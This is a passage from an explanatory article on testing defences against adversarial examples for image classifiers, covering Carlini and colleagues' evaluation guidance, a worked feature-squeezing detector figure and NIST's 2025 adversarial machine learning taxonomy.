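In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and others do not tell researchers to avoid the old attacks. They ask researchers to state what the attacker knows and may change, to design an adaptive attack for the defence, and to include at least one attack that needs no gradients. They also suggest checks that would expose a badly run test: many-step attacks should do better than one-step attacks, success should rise with ε, and an attack with no limit on ε should eventually succeed every time. The figures from Hummel and colleagues pass the first two checks and, at ε = 0.3, come close to passing the third.

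The guidance also recommends scoring each image by the worst result over all attacks, which would change the feature squeezing result. The detector missed eight of 433 successful adversarial examples, or 1.8%. If those eight came from different seed images, an attacker who tried every setting would have evaded the detector on at least 8% of the 100 seed images.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar position in the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, where it says that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. It describes a cycle in which researchers design defences against weak attackers and others then break them with stronger attacks. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The four families here are evasion attacks,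 because they alter the inputs to a trained model. NIST names three kinds of defence, none of them detectors, that have held up best against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification.
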